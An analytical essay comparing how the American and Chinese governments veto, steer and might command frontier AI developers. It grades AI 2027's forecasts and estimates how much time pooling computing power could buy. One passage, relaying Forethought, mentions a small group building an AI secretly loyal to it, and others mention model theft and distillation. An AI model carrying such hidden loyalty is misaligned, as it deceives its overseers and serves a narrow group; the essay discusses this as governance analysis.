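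Congress could restrain the president. Democrats won majorities in November, and Engadget expects them to investigate the companies' dealings with the administration. Congress could also tighten control over the companies. Representative Lori Trahan complained that Clayton's Force lacked a strategy backed by Congress, and Anthropic itself wants a transparent law that lets the government block unsafe releases. If Congress passes one, the government's veto over releases will be easier to challenge but also more routine.

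### What money protects

American developers' wealth makes them harder to steer with money than Chinese ones and leaves the government little to allocate. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, roughly eleven times DeepSeek's reported valuation that autumn. A company of that size can give up a contract worth at most $100 million a year, whereas a few hundred million yuan from a city fund can matter a great deal to a Chinese start-up. American developers also lead in computing power, so no official has to approve their next cluster.

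Money did not help with Fable, because even a rich company's product earns nothing while an order keeps it offline. Bove notes that the risk of another shutdown made Anthropic's plans to list its shares less certain. Hegseth's ban on business with contractors was similarly dangerous, because a laboratory that rents its computing power from defence contractors can lose it if the government puts pressure on them.

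### Are the two systems converging?

There is a reasonable case that the American and Chinese governments are becoming more alike in how they control AI. In 2026 both applied or proposed export controls on AI models, and both now have officials examining models before release. Trump put his intelligence chief in charge of AI policy. A July 2025 order, an American counterpart to China's content rules, tells federal agencies to buy only models that are "ideologically neutral". McGuire traces the change in Washington to Anthropic's Mythos models, whose hacking skills alarmed officials who had opposed regulation. If growing capability is causing the change, stronger models should lead both governments to tighten control further.

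The two governments are most alike in their use of the veto, where both fear losing control of dangerous technology. They are much less alike elsewhere. The American content order applies to what agencies buy, while the Chinese rules apply to every chatbot open to the public. American laboratories have no internal Party organisations, and their engineers do not need permission to travel on holiday. American policy is also easily reversed. Biden's reporting requirement lasted about fifteen months and the Fable order eighteen days, so one eventful year is weak evidence of a lasting trend.

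### The starting gap

Beijing can veto many more kinds of activity than Washington can, but its vetoes are not much more forceful. It can stop chatbot launches, chip imports, foreign investments and researchers' trips, and it routinely does. Washington has publicly stopped one developer's models, though they were among the most capable in the world.

The Chinese government steers its AI developers moderately more than the American government does. Chinese companies adjust their models' answers, their hardware and their ownership to suit officials, while American pressure has centred on military use and security. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand and remained one of the leading developers. No Chinese developer is publicly known to have refused a comparable demand, so it is unknown whether one could do so and survive.

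So far, the Chinese government controls the allocation of chips to AI developers only slightly more than the American government does. China's planning ministry has let two companies import a small number of H200s, while Washington has assigned no chips to American developers. The difference would be much larger if Chinese officials also decided who gets Huawei's AI chips.

There is no visible gap between the United States and China in how far the government commands AI developers. Hegseth's threat came closer to a command than anything on the Chinese public record, although it concerned the terms of use for a finished model. But a similar threat to DeepSeek would probably never have reached a court or a newspaper.

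## What a state-led start would change in a gradual takeoff

Neither Beijing nor Washington is publicly known to command its country's frontier AI developers, but that could change during a takeoff that lasts for years. A state-led AI effort in China would have some advantages and some serious drawbacks. Washington's response to such an effort, or to a mistaken belief that one exists, could matter as much as the effort itself.

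### Two forecasts of Chinese mobilisation

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the Party would make an extraordinary effort once it took AGI seriously, and would catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. He thought the 7-nanometre chips China could already make were good enough, and that electricity would be the scarce input for the largest clusters. In ten years, China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States had in total. He expected America's lead in algorithms to be equivalent to having a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, but thought the laboratories' security was so poor that China could steal the algorithms.

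Aschenbrenner was right about electricity but has so far been wrong about what would be scarce, although he did call the number of chips China could make an open question. China has power to spare but is short of chips. DeepSeek reportedly wanted 200,000 from Huawei and got 16,000. Much of the know-how has also left America through distillation, which requires customer accounts rather than spies. Theft does happen. An American court convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit two Chinese companies, and a ruling in August partly overturned the conviction, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). But Ding had founded his own start-up, so his case is poor evidence of a national plan.

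*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors, presents a similar argument as a dated story. In the story, China's General Secretary, who had distrusted software companies, commits to AI in mid-2026 and begins to nationalise the research. The developers first have to share information. Over the following year the best researchers merge into a collective led by "DeepCent", a fictional company. The state builds a guarded zone for them at Tianwan, the world's largest nuclear power station, and sends most new chips there. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the leading American model.

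The 2027 events are not yet due, but the earlier ones can be compared with what had happened by December 2026.

| *AI 2027*, mid to late 2026 | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models about six months behind | About half a year, perhaps more | Right |
| China has 12% of the world's AI computing power, or 3 million H100-equivalents | Estimates of 5% to 10%, and of 2.8 to 4.6 million | Roughly right |
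| Huawei makes 2 million chips in a year | About 750,000 in 2026, by the leaked DeepSeek transcript | Too high |
| The state starts to nationalise AI research | No public sign of it | Wrong so far |
| Almost half the country's AI computing power works for one collective | The best-measured site, Huawei's at Horinger, has 2% to 3% | Wrong so far |
| Over 80% of new chips go to one zone | DeepSeek reportedly got 2% of Huawei's output | Wrong so far |
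| Companies share ideas, then model weights, within the collective | Many share both by publishing them to everybody | Wrong about the reason |

The authors did well where they extended trends and badly where they guessed at a political decision. The last four rows all depend on that decision, so they are closer to one mistake than to four. The chip row also weakens a complaint, made in a discussion of Huawei's paper *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, that the scenario's forecast of computing power almost ignored Chinese production. If anything, the authors expected too much of Huawei, although some of the chips it now makes are better than the ones they counted.

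In August 2026, on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario was meant to be as plausible as possible given its level of detail, and that specific hypotheses are useful even when each one is unlikely. That is a fair standard for grading it. By that standard, the absence of the predicted zone at Tianwan hardly counts against the scenario, but the absence of the predicted nationalisation does, because the rest of the Chinese story depends on it.

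Slower AI progress does not fully explain why the nationalisation in *AI 2027* has not begun, because its trigger in the story was political, and Chinese leaders have since given AI a good deal of attention without merging any laboratories. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable AI progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Adjusting the story to that pace would move the start of nationalisation from mid-2026, about 15 months after publication, to about March 2027, 23 months after publication.

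### What Beijing would gain

If the Chinese state already ran its AI laboratories, it would not have to take them over during a takeoff. Washington probably would have to take over American ones, and the Anthropic case gives some idea of the difficulty. That dispute, over two contract clauses, began in autumn 2025 and was still in the courts a year later. A fight over a whole company would also involve shareholders, Congress and researchers who can resign. China's advantage would last roughly as long as the American handover, provided the handover came when a few months mattered.

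That advantage is easy to overstate, because a government can get a lot without taking a company over. Anthropic, for example, shut off Fable 5 within hours of an order. China would also have disputes, though between officials rather than in court. Several ministries want a say over AI, and Hangzhou and Beijing each subsidise companies that a merger might move elsewhere. A state-led start would mean that officials had settled these disputes beforehand, and nothing suggests that they have.

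The advantage that American analysts worry about most is the state's ability to gather a country's AI computing power into one project. In a market, a laboratory has to outbid its rivals for chips or buy the rivals. A ministry could reassign the chips by order, though this would help only if the chips work well together and the ministry picks the right laboratory.

Beijing has announced a different kind of pooling. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) describes a plan that officials and engineers presented in July 2026 to join the country's computing resources into a single grid over decades, so that anyone could draw on it like electricity. Serving every factory and hospital this way is nearly the opposite of giving half the chips to one laboratory. A new state-owned company, the National Data Group, will do something similar for data by consolidating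 what regions and industries now hold separately (The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*). Both schemes may still add to the state's influence, because whoever runs a grid can cut a customer off.

Central control would also make secrecy easier. The state could move researchers to a guarded site, stop them from publishing and keep model weights off the internet. In *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks on the Chinese zone do little damage because its computers have no outside connections.

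Secrecy is most useful to the leader, though, and China is not ahead. Its developers gain more from American openness than they would lose through their own leaks, and their published weights have won them customers abroad. Concentration also has a security drawback. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from a British research group, argues that a single project has fewer systems to protect and more money to do it, but also gives enemies a stronger reason to attack, and to attack early. A very large project also has more staff and buildings to infiltrate. Forethought was writing about the West, but the same would be true of Tianwan.

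### How much time pooling buys

A small calculation helps to show how much pooling could be worth. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose that the leading developer holds a share s of the country's AI computing power and that the state raises this to p. If the developer's computing power would otherwise have grown by a factor of g a year, pooling gives it at once what it would have had later. The time saved, in years, is

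ln(p/s) / ln(g) − d

where ln is the natural logarithm and d is the time that the laboratory loses to the reorganisation.

Raising a leading developer's share of the country's computing power from 15% to 50%, the share in *AI 2027*, would give it 3.3 times as much. If computing power grows fivefold a year, pooling would save about nine months, before counting any delay. A leader that starts with 25% would save only five months. By the same calculation, a country with a fifth of its rival's computing power is twelve months behind.

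The fivefold figure for China's deficit in AI computing power is out of date. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cited an Epoch AI estimate that the United States had about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China 15%. More recent estimates give the United States seven to sixteen times as much as China.

| Growth a year | Saved by pooling, 15% to 50% | Saved by pooling, 25% to 50% | Cost of a sevenfold deficit | Cost of a sixteenfold deficit |
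|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 16 months | 9 months | 25 months | 36 months |
| 5 times | 9 months | 5 months | 15 months | 21 months |
| 13 times | 6 months | 3 months | 9 months | 13 months |

Each growth rate has some basis. China's AI computing power reached 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to Chinese figures in 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), so g is about 2.5. Five is roughly the rate at which the largest training runs grew in the early 2020s. The 13 is worked backwards from an Institute for Progress finding, relayed by Heffernan, that a sixteenfold American advantage in training compute would imply a lead of about 13 months if nobody distilled. For the formula to give that lead, g has to be about 13. This rate is higher than the other two because researchers also learn to do more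 with each chip, so a given stock of hardware falls behind sooner.

Pooling does not make up the national deficit in any row. The Institute for Progress estimates that China has 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about 1 million of them rented abroad and now hard to keep. A pooled project with half of the remainder would start with 1.8 million on paper, about what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025.

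Losing six months would cut the nine-month gain in the middle row to three months and turn the five-month gain into a small loss. Nobody knows how long the delay, d, would be. Aschenbrenner compares a Chinese awakening to Google's after ChatGPT appeared, and says Google needed a year and a half to put up a serious fight. A loss that long would exceed any pooling gain in the table, but the real loss should be smaller because a laboratory keeps working while it reorganises.

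The formula overestimates how far DeepSeek lags. OpenAI had about 85 times as much computing power as DeepSeek, so even with g at 13 the formula predicts a gap of 21 months, but CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. OpenAI uses many of its chips to serve customers, DeepSeek is unusually good at saving computation, and the Institute for Progress thinks distillation recovers about half of the American lead. Whatever the mix of these causes, hardware explains less of the gap than the formula assumes, and the gains in the table are probably closer to upper limits than to best guesses.

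The calculation leaves out several other things:

- **Whether the chips work together.** The Chinese figures count 52 centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each, and the formula assumes that any of them could join one training run.
- **What the chips are doing now.** Liu Wenqiang, an official at a Chinese industry research centre, expects answering users to take 85% of the country's AI computing power. With only 15% left for research, a state that wanted half for one project would have to take about two-fifths of the chips that serve the public.
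- **Slower growth.** The same forecast has capacity reaching about 10,000 exaflops by 2030, which is growth of around 40% a year. At that rate, pooling from 15% to 50% would save more than three years, because the laboratory could no longer just wait for more chips. Such forecasts have a poor record. Tao cites one of 2,782 exaflops by 2028, a level China had nearly reached by September 2026 if both counts use the same measure.
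- **The rival.** The United States can pool too, and its leader would gain in the same way.

Pooling also works only once. A laboratory that jumps from 15% to 50% cannot make the same jump next year.

### What central control would cost

Most AI research experiments fail. In a national project, a failure can end somebody's career as well as waste money, so managers may choose safer experiments than a company would and hide bad results. DeepSeek reportedly went back to Nvidia chips when training on Huawei's failed, but a project with the political purpose of proving that Chinese chips work might have kept trying for another year.

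China's nuclear programme is the obvious counterexample. State scientists tested a bomb in 1964, when the country was poor and its politics were much harsher than today. They succeeded partly because senior officials protected them. But they also knew that a bomb was possible and roughly how one worked. Frontier AI researchers have no finished example to copy beyond the latest American releases, which would help a state project catch up much more than they would help it lead.

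Bad information is a related problem, because officials who allocate chips depend on reports from people who want them. In 1958 local cadres reported impossible grain harvests because their superiors had asked for them. The leadership now has a good check on exaggeration, since anyone can download a Chinese model and test it. Keeping a project secret to protect it from spies would remove that check and make it harder for the government to scrutinize the project. Even now, the internet regulator apparently needed Anthropic's report to learn where DeepSeek was sending police data.

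Censorship may also narrow what reaches officials. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* found that many Chinese reports on the scenario left out China, DeepCent and the race between the United States and China. This is weak evidence about what the leadership sees, since it has its own briefings, but mid-level officials and engineers read the ordinary press.

Losing competition is probably the largest drawback. About a dozen developers now try different ideas, and outsiders such as Xiaomi and Meituan can still do unexpectedly well. Forethought lists bureaucracy and reduced innovation among the effects that might cancel the speed gained from pooling. A government could keep rival teams inside one project, but each would get less computing power. If two teams evenly split the pooled half of the country's total, each would have 25%. In the example above, a leader that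 began with 15% would then save four months instead of nine.

Losing foreign talent would hurt China less than it first appears. Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that nobody who worked on DeepSeek's V2 model had returned from overseas. The recruits China would risk losing are mostly Chinese researchers working abroad, who might come home to join a start-up but not to work on a guarded campus they need permission to leave.

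This would hurt the United States more, because its laboratories employ many foreigners. In *AI 2027*, the Pentagon requires security clearances at the leading American company, which then sidelines or dismisses some of its foreign staff. The real order on Fable 5 covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

### How Washington might answer

Americans were calling for a national AGI project before there was any evidence of a Chinese one. In 2024 a congressional commission on China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). The same paper warns that a careless or insecure project could damage national security more than leaving development to companies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists nationalisation, public-private partnerships and government-led coalitions as possible routes to a national project,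 and leaves open whether there should be one enormous project or several under one authority. It adds that a successful project would probably have to prevent unauthorised AI development elsewhere by absorbing friendly developers and blocking hostile ones.

Forethought has the fullest analysis of whether the West should centralise AI development in a single project. Such a project could combine computing power and lengthen the American lead, leaving time to slow down when AI becomes most dangerous. But politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it harder to pause. China might centralise in response, perhaps more efficiently, or blockade Taiwan to slow the Americans. Forethought is open about how unsure it is, but its best guess is that centralisation would do net harm, mainly because it concentrates power. With no competitors, fewer outsiders would have the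 expertise to expose wrongdoing, and a small group could more easily build an AI that was secretly loyal to it.

They also reject the claim that a single project is inevitable. Rising training costs push toward fewer projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can both recover their training costs. A government that wants influence for security reasons can get it through contracts.

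Some developments since 2024 favour centralising American AI development. Forethought concedes that centralising might work better if China lacked the chips to respond, and chips are now China's tightest constraint. A national project might therefore lengthen America's lead by more than Forethought expected. A longer lead would not reduce the concentration of power, however, and the United States already has seven to sixteen times China's computing power without a national project. Forethought has also explored joint development by several governments in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), though it does not plan to take most of that work further.

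The worse danger is that Washington responds to a Chinese AGI project that does not exist. Experts disagree about how much Beijing wants AGI, and according to The Wire China, most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that it is imminent. A president who wrongly assumed that China was racing to build AGI would give its leaders their best reason yet to start such a project.

Something like this happened with missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and satellites soon showed that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles. The United States built about a thousand anyway, and the Soviet Union then spent the decade catching up.

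American preparations affect Beijing, which weakens the hawkish argument that ignoring a real Chinese project could be disastrous while preparing for an imaginary one only wastes money. That argument also sets no limit on how much to prepare. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer, and she infers from their policies that the answer is "the larger, the better". Better security at American laboratories and closer watch on Chinese data centres are useful whether or not the Chinese project is real, and neither requires an American national project.

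State-led AI development in China would also reduce private contact between laboratories. Researchers now read each other's papers, meet at conferences and test each other's open models, so each side knows roughly where the other stands. Chinese travel permits and American restrictions are already reducing these contacts. In October the Homeland Security Department ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. China's commerce ministry objected and urged Washington to use the official AI dialogue between the two governments, The Korea Times reports.

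The official channel has one advantage, which is that a government that commands its laboratories can make a promise on behalf of all of them. Chinese officials might struggle to do that today. But the other side would find the promise harder to check if there were no published models to examine. State control also doesn't have to end contact between scientists. Soviet researchers, all of them state employees, attended the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons from 1957 and kept talking to Western colleagues when their governments were barely talking.

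### From veto to command

The Party can stop almost anything a developer does, which gives its leaders a way to threaten a company. For the Party to run the developers once AI becomes important enough, as many people infer it will, its leaders would also have to want control and keep the researchers working well after taking over.

The reported interventions show how fast Beijing can move. Travel rules went from advice to compulsory approval in little more than a year, and the Manus ban and the draft export list each took about four months. But each of these gave the state a wider veto. The one exception was Ant, where more than two years passed before Jack Ma gave up control. In that case regulators already knew how a lender should work, whereas no ministry has comparable rules for frontier research.

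Allocation would be the easiest next step. The planning ministry already decides who may import H200s, and Huawei and SMIC have strong reasons to accept a list of favoured customers. This might take months once the Politburo had decided. Working command would take longer, probably a year or more. *AI 2027* predicted that Beijing would hurry, and still allowed a year just for merging the researchers.

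It is also unclear whether higher stakes would push Beijing toward control. If the cycle that the Carnegie Endowment describes continues, Beijing would loosen control as the American lead grew and take command when it felt confident or expected a war. But the cycle may not hold, because softening the rules for chatbots, as officials did in 2023, is a much smaller decision than leaving a decisive weapon in private hands.

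The length of the takeoff affects all this more than the starting arrangement does. A takeoff lasting weeks in December 2026 would leave private companies in charge in both countries. The AI Futures Project extrapolates from its grading to a takeoff from about mid-2028 to mid-2030. On that schedule, Beijing would have a year and a half before the takeoff and two years during it, which is enough time to move from a veto to allocation and perhaps command. Washington would have the same amount of time but would have to spend more of it in court and in Congress.

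The clearest early sign that the change had begun would be a ministry turning down a platform's paid order for Huawei chips so that another laboratory could have them. Other signs would include officials posting researchers from one company to another, several well-known people leaving different laboratories in the same month without announcing where they had gone, and a single site growing to several hundred thousand chips. DeepSeek's prospectus could also show that the national AI fund has a veto over research plans, or the Party could put one named official in charge of several developers.

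It would also be a sign of state command if several Chinese laboratories stopped publishing papers and weights within a few weeks of each other, or if the commerce ministry ended the automatic licences it has promised for open releases. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the two countries must be building a bomb. If only one company stopped publishing, that would be much weaker evidence, because it may only have found something worth selling. A new plan that mentions AGI, another state fund or a longer list of people who need permission to travel would not show that the state had taken command, since Beijing has done all of these while leaving the research to the companies.
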